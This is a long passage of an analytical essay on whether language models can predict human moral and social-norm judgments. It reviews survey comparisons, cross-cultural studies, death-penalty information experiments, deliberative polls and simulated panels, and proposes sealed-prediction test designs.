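The survey's averages had a median standard error of 0.32. With 40 ratings per scenario, that implies that people's ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the typical person would miss the average by about 1.6. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68, close to the 0.7 expected from a predictor whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.9.

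A much worse model would also have beaten most people. Over 50 scenarios, the answers that happen to fall close to the average and those that happen to fall far from it largely balance out, so nearly everyone whose ratings have the usual spread would miss by an average of about 1.3 to 1.9. A model that missed by 1.2 would beat almost all of them. The panellists in the smell study had the same disadvantage, because they described what they smelled instead of guessing the panel's average.

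A small survey is a harder standard to beat than a single person. Averaging the opinions of five randomly chosen people would predict the group's average about as well as GPT-4.5 did, with an error whose standard deviation is 2/√5, or about 0.9. The model is quicker and cheaper than such a survey, but its result sounds less remarkable when described as "as good as five people" rather than "better than all 555".

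Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting their personal preference less than what they think the shared norm is. On this view, people and models are estimating the same thing. That is plausible for belching in a lift, which even people who don't mind it know to be rude, but much less plausible for moral questions. A vegetarian who calls eating meat wrong can know that most people disagree.

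Strimling and colleagues recommended that future research add the missing control by asking people to predict the average too, and the team has since done this. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) compared six models with 320 people who estimated the average ratings for the 555 scenarios. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, although the average of a varied group is seldom at either end of the scale. The models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from the difference in tasks, although being more accurate than the average person is a weaker claim than being more accurate than everyone.

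People in this study made different errors, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models shared their errors. Combinations of people and models did best. Suppose the five strangers' average and the model's estimate each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.9. If those errors are unrelated, the midpoint between the two estimates has an error with a standard deviation of only about 0.64. Asking a model and a few people is therefore a better way to estimate the average judgment than asking either alone.

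### Whose average?

All of these ratings came from the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well newer models predict norms in other countries. It used a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, which covered 150 scenarios rated from −2.5 to 2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average ratings in each society.

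The models underestimated how much societies differ. For a typical scenario, the spread of a model's estimates across societies was less than half the spread in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33, though they did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

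A model can predict the norms within each society fairly well and still fail this test. Laughing at a funeral is worse than laughing at a party almost everywhere, so a single worldwide list of ratings would get most comparisons between scenarios right. The models' predictions were off by an average of 0.68 to 0.93 points, or 14–19% of the scale's length, compared with 8–10% in the American study before rounding. This comparison is rough because the scenarios and samples differed. About 70% of the participants were students, so the samples weren't nationally representative, but the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples.

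When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. When the answers were compared with what people in the 90 societies had actually said, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th for closeness. Someone who asks a model what "people" think may therefore get the model's inaccurate estimate of what Americans think. If moral correctness depends on the responses of a particular group, the question has to name that group, and even then the model may not accurately predict how that group differs from others.

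### When a prejudice improves the score

Suppose people in a prejudiced town rate how appropriate it is for a Roma family to eat in the local café. Their average rating is 3 out of 9, but it would be 9 if they were informed, impartial and calm. One model's rating is 3 and another's is 9. A test that scores models by their distance from the actual average gives the first model a perfect score and the second an error of 6 points.

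Averaging does not remove a shared bias, so a model that perfectly predicts the average reproduces all of it. Moving the answer from 3 towards 9 would bring it closer to the target response but worsen the score by the same amount.

A model trained on human writing may well learn such prejudices. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. This is a working assumption rather than a finding, but it would explain why a model predicts common opinions well and why it would predict common prejudices just as well.

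The first model's predictions are fine if the question is what the townspeople think. It would be a mistake to treat its score as a measure of moral judgment. Strimling and colleagues claim only that their models predict social norms. For much of etiquette the distinction hardly matters. Whether mumbling in a cinema is rude, for example, depends largely on whether the other people there mind it. The test is therefore most informative for manners, where the average judgment is close to the right answer, and least informative where a majority may be wronging somebody.

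In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues object to treating the average judgment as morally correct. They mainly criticize Delphi, a 2021 system that learned from crowdsourced judgments to answer moral questions such as whether one may kill a bear to save a child. They contrast such systems with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that it is a "category error" to treat morality as the same kind of thing as the ox's weight, which anyone could check on a scale.

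They give anti-Roma discrimination as an example of a majority view in parts of Europe, and they compare today's majorities with those that once accepted slavery. In their view, moral opinion changes through debate and dissent. They call turning existing opinions into verdicts "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part or argue back.

Someone who thinks moral correctness is response-dependent can accept most of this. On that view, the crowd can be right or wrong about the target response, though nothing can measure that response the way a scale measures weight. Many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved or profited from enslaving them. Because they were not both informed and impartial, their agreement was poor evidence of the target response. The disagreement is about whether any survey, however carefully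 run, could replace the debate. Talat and colleagues think it could not. Their argument also raises the practical worry that if a system many people consult keeps presenting the majority's view as the answer, dissenters may find it harder to change anyone's mind, and the next survey will then find the same majority.

Yet most tests of models' moral judgment still compare verdicts with a standard like this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 scored models against a reference standard, such as crowdsourced answers or experts' judgments. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the standard. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about morality, so researchers should test for reasonableness and consistency instead. Consistency is a weak substitute, as the DeepMind experiment with dilemmas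 from novels showed. Reasonableness is more promising because it allows several acceptable answers. But someone has to decide which answers are acceptable, and the residents of the prejudiced town might well rule out the right one.

### Where people disagree

An average also hides how divided people are. If half of the participants rate bringing a dog on a bus as 1 and the other half rate it as 8, the average is 4.5 and every participant misses it by 3.5. A model that answers 4.5 beats all of them with a rating that nobody gave.

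*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines how models handle divided opinion by comparing whole distributions of verdicts from models and people. The researchers took personal conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, had a model rewrite them, and kept only those the model could no longer identify as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each, either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The researchers then asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

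The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. The gap grew as people became more divided, reaching about 34 percentage points on evenly split dilemmas for the GPT models, the best family in the test. A model would have roughly that gap if it gave one verdict 84% of the time where people split 50–50. A mixed panel of models did a little better, with a gap of about 30 points. Even the best models often settled on one verdict in these divided cases, usually "acceptable".

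Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured the gap. A model that always sided with the majority would be off by only 5 points where 95% of people agreed, but by 50 points where they split evenly. The result shows that sampling a model's verdicts many times is a poor way to simulate a crowd. It doesn't show that the models can't predict how people will divide, because Russo and colleagues asked for the model's own verdict, while Strimling and colleagues asked for a forecast. A model that always answers "acceptable" might still be able to predict whether people nearly all agree or are split. Researchers could test this by asking each model what percentage of people would find the behaviour acceptable and scoring the answer against the same 32 verdicts.

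Even so, the finding limits what can be concluded from a high average score. Almost any competent model will score well on cases where nearly everyone agrees, and people seldom need advice about those cases. Reports on a moral instrument should therefore separate results for cases where people agree from results for cases where they don't, and should include how well the model predicts the size of the minority. For two people who still disagree after careful thought, a forecast of a 52% to 48% split is more informative than a confident "acceptable".

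Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. They used another model to identify the values in each explanation and sorted them into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common kinds made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. The models mentioned autonomy far more than any other value, in 22.3% of cases, compared with 5.5% for people.

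### The same verdict for different reasons

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) chose 500 short cases from an existing set of moral questions. They asked people and models to judge the cases and, for many of them, to pick their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict on 88–89% of cases.

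In one case someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people who judged it said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while every model labeled the excuse morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, people's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people did.

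The evidence for a gap between people and models is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because people didn't agree much with one another about the reasons either. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. The overlap between two people averaged 0.42 in the cases about everyday wrongdoing and 0.27 in the cases about excuses, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 between a person and a model. The three leading models overlapped far more with one another, at 0.69 and 0.48. So two people differ in their reasons almost as much as a person and a model do, but models seem to share one way of explaining their verdicts, while people's explanations vary more. Only five people took part, three per case, and they had similar Central European backgrounds.

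A reason picked from a list also doesn't show what produced the verdict, as the researchers point out. A better test would change the driver's excuse to "No because I bought this car yesterday," which is still irrelevant to the toll but no longer involves any wrongdoing. A judge who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant should reject this one too, while a judge who relied on the theft would no longer have that reason to reject it. Researchers could make many such pairs and compare only the verdicts, without trusting anyone's explanation.

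Predicting the average on familiar cases mostly doesn't require knowing the reasons behind people's judgments. Those reasons matter much more for estimating a target response, because the model has to work out how the judgments would change. For example, accurate figures on abduction should soften people's harsh verdict on the parent who leaves a ten-year-old at home. A model that gives the same harsh rating because the parent was disrespectful to the child matches people today, but those figures would give it no reason to soften its rating.

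## The death penalty: testing a prediction about informed opinion

To test a prediction about how people would judge if they knew more, researchers can give them the relevant facts. The best-known prediction of this kind came from Justice Thurgood Marshall in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court struck down Georgia's death penalty. Marshall agreed with the result and claimed that Americans would reject the punishment if they knew the facts about it. Social scientists have been testing his claim ever since, and their studies are rare examples of experiments on an idealised moral response.

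### What Marshall predicted

The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and courts had often asked whether a punishment shocks the public's conscience. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall (1972) thought opinion polls were little help in answering this, because most people knew almost nothing about the death penalty. He thought courts should ask instead whether people "fully informed as to the purposes of the penalty and its liabilities" would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable", and he predicted that the average citizen, once informed, would.

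This is a response-dependent standard, and its only idealising condition is information. Marshall expected people to react subjectively and emotionally, and did not require them to be rational. They needed only the information available at the time. A researcher can get much closer to Marshall's informed citizen than to Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything and is dispassionate.

Marshall listed the facts that he thought would persuade people, including that the death penalty deters murder no better than life imprisonment, that it costs more, and that murderers usually behave well in prison and after their release. For anyone still hesitating, he added that some innocent people had been executed and that courts imposed the penalty unequally. Of the 455 people executed for rape since 1930, 405 were black.

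Marshall recognized that these facts might convince people that the death penalty was unwise without convincing them that it was immoral, because they might still want retribution. Later researchers turned this into an exception to his prediction. Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* lists as a separate hypothesis that information will not affect people who support the death penalty for retributive reasons. But Marshall made no such exception in *Furman*. He argued that nobody had seriously defended retribution as a legitimate goal of American society, and he could not believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance". If informed retributivists still support the death penalty, that fits the researchers' version of the prediction but counts against Marshall's.

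### From one essay to forty hours of classes

Vidmar and Sarat (1976) reported the first test in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, and Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001) describe its method in *Executing the Innocent*. A random sample of 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, answered questions about the death penalty and read one of four essays. One essay disputed the deterrence argument. Another described discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. A third combined the two, and a control group read about something else. Support fell substantially among people who had read about the death penalty, but opponents did not become a majority. The session took about an hour and left no time for reflection.

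*Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes* (Vidmar and Dittenhoffer, 1981), a Canadian study of 39 undergraduates, gave people more to read and more time. The informed group read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then met for discussion. The share opposed to the death penalty rose from about 33% to 71%, while the control group moved slightly towards support, so answering the questions twice doesn't explain the change. But the percentages are consistent with a group of only 21 people, in which the number of opponents would have grown from 7 to 15. The participants were also Canadian volunteers, whereas Marshall's prediction was about Americans.

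Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991) gave Americans far more information. As Clarke and colleagues report, 190 students at a university in Alabama took a class on the death penalty for two hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Another 82 students took other courses. Support for the death penalty fell modestly in the death penalty class, and most of its students still favoured it at the end. The students had chosen their courses, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Wright, Bohm and Jamieson (1995) found only a slight fall in a smaller comparison, among 38 students in a similar class.

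Some writers have summed up this evidence too favourably. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who cite Marshall as a precedent for their kidney proposal, write that Vidmar and Sarat's study confirmed his hypothesis. *What the American People Really Think About Capital Punishment* (2021), a column on the legal website Verdict, makes the weaker claim that research has shown Marshall was right to expect opposition to grow as people learn more. That is defensible, because support for the penalty fell in most of the studies. But Marshall also predicted that the "great mass of citizens" would find the penalty immoral, and only the small Canadian study came close to that. *Why Do You Think They Call It Capital Punishment* more accurately calls the Amherst study's support for Marshall's hypothesis "at best partial".

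Marshall predicted that informed people would find the death penalty unjust, and even a large fall in support would not quite show that. A student who learns that executions cost more than life imprisonment may stop favouring them without finding them any more unjust. To test his claim, researchers need to ask people whether the punishment is wrong as well as whether they favour it.

Marshall could reply that nobody in these studies was fully informed. He had already made a similar argument in his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, when he considered whether the new death penalty laws that many states passed after 1972 undercut his conclusion. He decided they didn't, because laws passed by poorly informed people don't refute a claim about informed ones. But Marshall never said how much people have to know, so a defender can blame any unwelcome result on too little information. Unless somebody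 fixes the amount in advance, no experiment can show the prediction was wrong.

### Choosing the facts

Nearly everything on Marshall's list counts against the death penalty, and so did the essays in Amherst. A supporter could have compiled a different list of true statements, such as ones about what particular victims suffered or about murderers who escaped and killed again. The supporter might also have included a 1975 study by the economist Isaac Ehrlich, which claimed that executions prevent murders. People who read that list would be better informed too, and they might well become more supportive of the death penalty.

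A researcher can make a test circular by how they select information. If they include a fact because it ought to turn people against the death penalty, they build into the briefing the verdict that the panel is supposed to reach independently. Checking that every statement is true doesn't solve this, because the bias comes from what the researcher leaves out.

The choice of facts affects the result even when all of them support the same side. Lambert and Clarke (2001), in *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty*, had 730 students at a Michigan university read one of three essays. An essay about the risk of condemning innocent people reduced support slightly, while one about deterrence made no significant difference. A researcher who used only the deterrence essay would have concluded that information doesn't matter.

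Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. By the time of their article, Americans mostly defended the death penalty as deserved punishment, and people who think murderers deserve to die have little reason to care whether executions deter anyone. They do have a reason to care whether the prisoner is guilty, so facts about innocence might sway the people whom later researchers had exempted from Marshall's prediction. In their small pilot study, support weakened at every point on the scale, including among the strongest supporters, though few people changed their views dramatically. They used a convenience sample, so this result is only suggestive. But their argument is sound, and it implies that a person's moral view partly determines which facts are relevant to them.

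In a more recent test, an instructor at a small Catholic university in the northeastern United States surveyed 122 students before and after a semester-long course that presented arguments for and against the death penalty. The instructor tried not to reveal a personal opinion. Average opposition rose from 30.3 to 32.5 on a scale from 11 to 55. Opposition increased in 89 students, mostly by a small amount. There was no control group, so some of the increase might have happened without the course.

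The students' scores on 18 factual questions rose from 49% to 64%, so after a whole semester they still got more than a third wrong. Students who knew more at the end were more opposed to the death penalty. However, one of the "facts" was that societies often abolish the death penalty as they evolve. Someone who already thinks abolition is progress will find it easier to agree with that statement, so the test partly measured opinion.

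Supporters and opponents of the death penalty can each list facts and check the other side's for accuracy. One group of participants then reads the supporters' list, another reads the opponents', and a third reads a combined list, and their answers are compared as with any rival sets of idealising conditions. This is more informative than only using a list with half the facts from each side, which may misrepresent the evidence if most of it favours one side.

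### The same evidence, opposite reactions

People may respond in opposite ways to the same material. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and afterwards they reported that their original views had become stronger.

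Opposite shifts like these can cancel out in a group's average, as opposite effects of wording can. A model that predicted no change could then get a perfect score despite being wrong about every person.

The result is also a problem for the idea of a single target response, because it suggests that more information would make people disagree more. But the experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim. The researchers had picked students with firm views, and the students judged for themselves how much their views had changed, so they may have been reporting how confident they felt. The students also received conflicting evidence about one question, whereas the people in Amherst read essays that all pointed in one direction, and their support for the death penalty fell.

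### When opinions drift back

Most of these studies ended when the essay or the course did. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More Than Ten Years After*, followed former students of a death penalty class for over a decade. On two questions about the punishment in general, support fell significantly by the end of the class but was back to its original level two to three years later. Sandys (1995) found no such return after about a year in a different class of 23 students. Her students' opinions may have lasted because they led many of the class discussions, or she may have asked too early to see support return to its original level.

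Suppose Anna supports the death penalty in January, opposes it after a course in May, and supports it again three years later. Whether her considered opinion is the one from May or the later one depends on why she changed back. If she has forgotten what she learned, her later opinion is no better informed than her first, so the May opinion is the better candidate. If she opposed the death penalty in May because her teacher and classmates did, her later opinion is more her own. The later opinion is also the better candidate if she remembers everything and has since thought of a better argument. Idealising conditions can also conflict, because Anna was probably best informed in May but may be calmer and more independent later.

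Researchers can separate some of these explanations by repeating the factual questions at the follow-up and checking whether people who still know the answers have also moved back toward their earlier views. They can also remind a randomly chosen half of the participants of the facts, preferably through someone other than the original teacher. If support falls again in that half, forgetting was probably part of the cause, though repeating a one-sided briefing may simply persuade people again.

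The follow-up also needs a control group, because national opinion changes too. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*, American support for the death penalty grew until the mid-1990s and has mostly declined since. Bohm and Vogel's students must have taken their class by the early 1990s, so national support was probably still rising when the students' support recovered. Their apparent return to their old view could be partly due to the national trend.

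People's opinions may also never converge. Bohm and Vogel found that race was a significant factor in every measure of opinion they used. If black and white students take the same class and still differ, their average opinion may not reflect the considered judgment of either group.

### Registering a model's prediction

Marshall's claim was hard to test because he left so much unspecified. A researcher testing a model can first choose the briefings and the panel without using the model, then put the model's predictions in a public registry before anyone takes part. The question should also be new, because a language model was probably trained on text about the death penalty studies.

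Suppose that 60% of people support some punishment, and the researcher randomly assigns 1,000 people to each of four groups:

| What the group reads | Predicted support | Actual support |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated article | 60% | 61% |
| Facts chosen by opponents | 45% | 50% |
| Facts chosen by supporters | 68% | 64% |
| Both sets of facts | 55% | 58% |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the shift for all three briefings but overestimates the size of each one. Its forecasts are off by 3.25 points on average, compared with 4.25 points for a forecast of 60% for every group. With groups of this size, each result has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the model's one-point advantage could be luck. The choice of facts matters more than any of the model's errors, since the groups that read the opponents' and the supporters' lists ended up 14 points apart.

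To test whether the model does better than people, researchers can ask participants to predict their own reactions. In a 1983 study, Ellsworth and Ross surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, and most said they would keep their opinion of the death penalty even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Researchers could ask the same question and then supply the facts. Suppose that all 1,000 participants say they won't change their minds, but 150 do. Their forecasts are right 85% of the time, and so is a model that always predicts no change. A model that predicts that 100 people will change their minds, 70 of whom do, is right 89% of the time.

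That would be an advantage over people's knowledge of themselves, but it might come from spotting waverers, who would have changed their answer whatever they read. The researcher can check by having the model also pick out likely changers in the group that read the unrelated article. If about 70% of those people change too, the model has predicted occasion noise, and the facts caused few of the changes.

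The registered prediction should also specify dates. The model could forecast support on the day, after one year and after three years, so that nobody can later pick the survey that best fits the prediction.

A model that passed would show only that it can predict how people respond to these particular briefings. Researchers can get some idea of the fully informed response by adding facts in stages and changing their order. If opinion settles at the same level in every order, further facts of the same kind would probably change little. If people who read about the victims first reach a different final opinion from people who read about wrongful convictions first, both opinions are informed and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

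## Predicting the verdicts of deliberating panels

Giving people facts may not be enough to bring out their considered judgment, because people also learn from defending a view to someone who disagrees, which they can do on a deliberating panel. If a model could predict a panel's verdict before the panel met, its prediction might be closer to the target response than a survey average is.

### What a panel is meant to remove

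A panel can reduce a bias that people share, whereas a larger survey only measures their mistaken average more precisely. Anna, Ben and Carla, for example, overestimated the risk of abduction when they judged the parent who left a ten-year-old at home. On a panel, they might hear from a criminologist that abductions by strangers are rare, and from a parent who works nights that a babysitter costs more than the shift pays.

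The best-known method is Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. As Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe it, a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, deliberate for a few days and fill it in again. Each element is there to remove a particular fault:

| Element | What it is meant to remove |
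|---|---|
| Random sample | Over-representation of people with strong views or spare time |
| Briefing checked by people on opposing sides | Ignorance of the facts and of the other side's arguments |
| Experts who disagree, and neutral fact checkers | Reliance on a single authority, and errors the briefing missed |
| Moderators who hide their own views | Neglect of some arguments, and domination by a few members |
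| Private final questionnaire | Pressure to agree with the group |

Members don't have to reach a decision together or vote by a show of hands, because a joint verdict can differ from what the members think. When groups of four or five people judge sacrificial dilemmas together, they tend to accept the sacrifice more readily than the same people do in private, both before and afterwards.

A private vote removes the pressure to hide one's opinion, but not the group's influence on that opinion. *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019) reports that people often matched their group's moral judgment even when it was clearly wrong by ordinary standards, and then generally came to agree with it in private.

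### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. Before and after, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions twice without attending.

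Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals, and by the end their averages had moved closer together on 22 of those. These are four of the 26:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
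| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.21 | 7.0 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The control group barely changed, so the weekend probably caused most of this shift. But the design can't separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the discussion. Fishkin and colleagues argue that discussion is essential, because in earlier polls that tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed little or not at all. The essays on the death penalty did change people's minds, so information alone can be enough.

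The changes may not have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the moderation of political attitudes as a short-term effect and includes a question about why participants eventually returned to their old views.

### Small groups and moral dilemmas

The Dallas proposals mixed moral and practical questions. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) studied plainly moral cases, with much less time for discussion. At a public event in Buenos Aires, people rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable four actions were, including a late abortion and secret, consensual sex between siblings who used contraception. They also rated their confidence. They then discussed each case in groups of three for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. Afterwards they rated the cases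 again alone. The analysis covered 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 at a conference in Vancouver. The Vancouver participants judged two cases and did not give final private ratings.

Groups agreed less often when their first ratings were further apart. The person with the middle rating had the most influence on the shared rating, especially if that person was confident. Groups were also more likely to agree if the middle person was confident and the others were not. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

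The median of the members' initial ratings is a simple baseline for any model meant to predict a small group's verdict. If three people start at 1, 8 and 9, their average is 6, but the middle rating of 8 is probably the better guess. A model that is no more accurate than the median has not been shown to predict the effect of discussion.

It also shows how much a small group's verdict depends on who is in it. Two people who disagree about an action may agree on a shared rating if the third member rates it 5 with great confidence, but not if the third member is hesitant. A single group of three is therefore a poor standard for a moral instrument, and even a large panel needs many groups so that these chance differences can average out.

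### The Habermas Machine

An early system, the Habermas Machine, used a language model inside the deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

Each member of a small group, usually of five, first writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One part of the system drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. Another part predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to run a simulated election. The members then rank the statements that did best in that election and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

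Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of trained but non-professional human mediators 56% of the time. Groups also became less divided, with the gap between the percentages on the two sides growing by about eight points on average. The gap didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation itself had an effect. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may have come more from the procedure than from the AI.

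Tessler's team also had a representative sample of 200 British people discuss the same nine questions in separate groups, which gives some evidence about whether groups change their minds in the same way. There was some sign of a common shift on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. But the same system wrote the statements for every group, and the groups had no experts or briefings, so they were less independent and less informed than a good test would require.

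The machine predicts which statement people will endorse and then influences what they endorse. A moral instrument would have to predict a panel's judgment without influencing it.

### Simulated panels

Researchers have since tried to replace the members of a panel with language models that play them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, did this for a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They had each of six models play 498 people, using real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming, leaving out anyone who chose neither side:

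| Stage | Real panel | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% | 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% | 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% | 49.1% |

Every simulation ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. A forecast that nobody would change sides would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, and the best simulation missed it by about 10. The real panel's total may have stayed steady because people moved in opposite directions and cancelled out, but the data from its later surveys don't show individual changes.

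The debates affected the final results less than they seemed to. When Jang and colleagues stopped the simulated citizens from seeing one another's remarks, the results differed by at most 9 points from those of the full debates. A transcript in which people politely answer one another is therefore poor evidence that the exchange changed anyone's mind.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found similar problems when five models simulated the Dallas participants and read balanced briefings. On questions about political opponents, such as whether those opponents think clearly, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on the 0–10 scale. The participants simulated by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Those simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, five to seven times the real change, and those simulated by DeepSeek hardly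 changed.

The comparison is unequal because the real participants also had a weekend of discussion. A control in the same study casts more doubt on what the simulated changes mean. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini instead read articles about pasta, gardening and chess, both models' simulated participants softened by 0.75 points. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. But the irrelevant articles moved the models' answers more than three times as far as the weekend moved people. About half of Gemini's 1.36-point shift may have had nothing to do with the arguments.

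In both studies, models role-played people instead of forecasting their verdicts. A model may simulate people poorly and still be able to estimate what percentage of a panel will favour an action. The Korean poll can't test this because all six models had already learned its outcome and named the correct side when asked directly, though giving the plant a fictional name made little difference to the simulations.

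No study appears to have had a model predict a panel's moral verdict. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses panels as a standard, but it compares how opinions changed in four large American Deliberative Polls with how models change their users' views.

### A sealed prediction

Researchers could run the missing test in five steps:

1. They write new moral cases and a briefing, choose the rules for recruiting members, and decide how to score the results, all without the model's help.
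2. They give a fixed version of the model the cases and the briefing. It predicts the panel's average final rating of each case and how widely the ratings will vary. An outside body keeps the predictions sealed until the panel has voted.
3. They randomly divide one sample of people into two panels, which meet separately with different moderators and experts. A control group answers the questions twice without meeting.
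4. Members rate the cases in private, deliberate, and rate them again in private.
5. The outside body opens the predictions, and the researchers compare them with the final ratings.

Sealing the prediction prevents the researchers from adjusting it afterwards and the panel members from following it. As in a test of Marshall's claim, the cases must be new to the model and be about whether an act is wrong, not just whether people favour it.

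Suppose that each panel has 169 members, in thirteen groups of thirteen, who rate four acts from 0 (fine) to 100 (very seriously wrong):

| Act | Panel A, final average | Panel A, first average | Panel B, final average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a dead mother's diary after promising to burn it | 48 | 62 | 51 | 54 |
| Raising a pupil's mark to save her scholarship | 44 | 40 | 41 | 45 |
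| Evicting a tenant who has lost his job | 60 | 71 | 64 | 58 |
| Selling a place in a queue for concert tickets | 36 | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| **Average distance from panel A's final average** | | **7.5** | **3.25** | **3.75** |

Suppose also that a typical member's own first rating was 21 points away from the panel's final average. The model came much closer than that, but so did panel A's first average, which requires no insight into deliberation. A more informative comparison is with a forecast that the average wouldn't change. The model's error was 3.75, half that forecast's 7.5, so the model seems to have anticipated much of the effect of deliberating.

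Panel B, which did the same thing as panel A with different people, was a little closer than the model. But its 3.25 points are not the best score possible, because both panels' averages include the accidents of who took part and what was said. A perfect model would predict the average over a great many panels of this kind, and its score would suffer only from panel A's accidents. If the two panels are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the perfect model would miss by about

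3.25 / √2 ≈ 2.3 points.

The model's own error is then roughly √(3.75² − 2.3²) ≈ 3 points. Agreement between panels sets the level a model could be expected to reach, as test-retest agreement does for a single person. Without that benchmark, a researcher couldn't tell whether missing by 3.75 points was good or bad.

Panels are noisier than their size suggests, because members of the same group hear the same arguments and tend to move together. With *n* members in groups of *m*, a panel is only as informative as

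*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent people, where *ρ* is the correlation between the final ratings of two members of the same group. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 169 members are worth about 77. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, two such panels would typically differ by about 3.2 points, as these two do. It's therefore better to add groups than to make each group larger.

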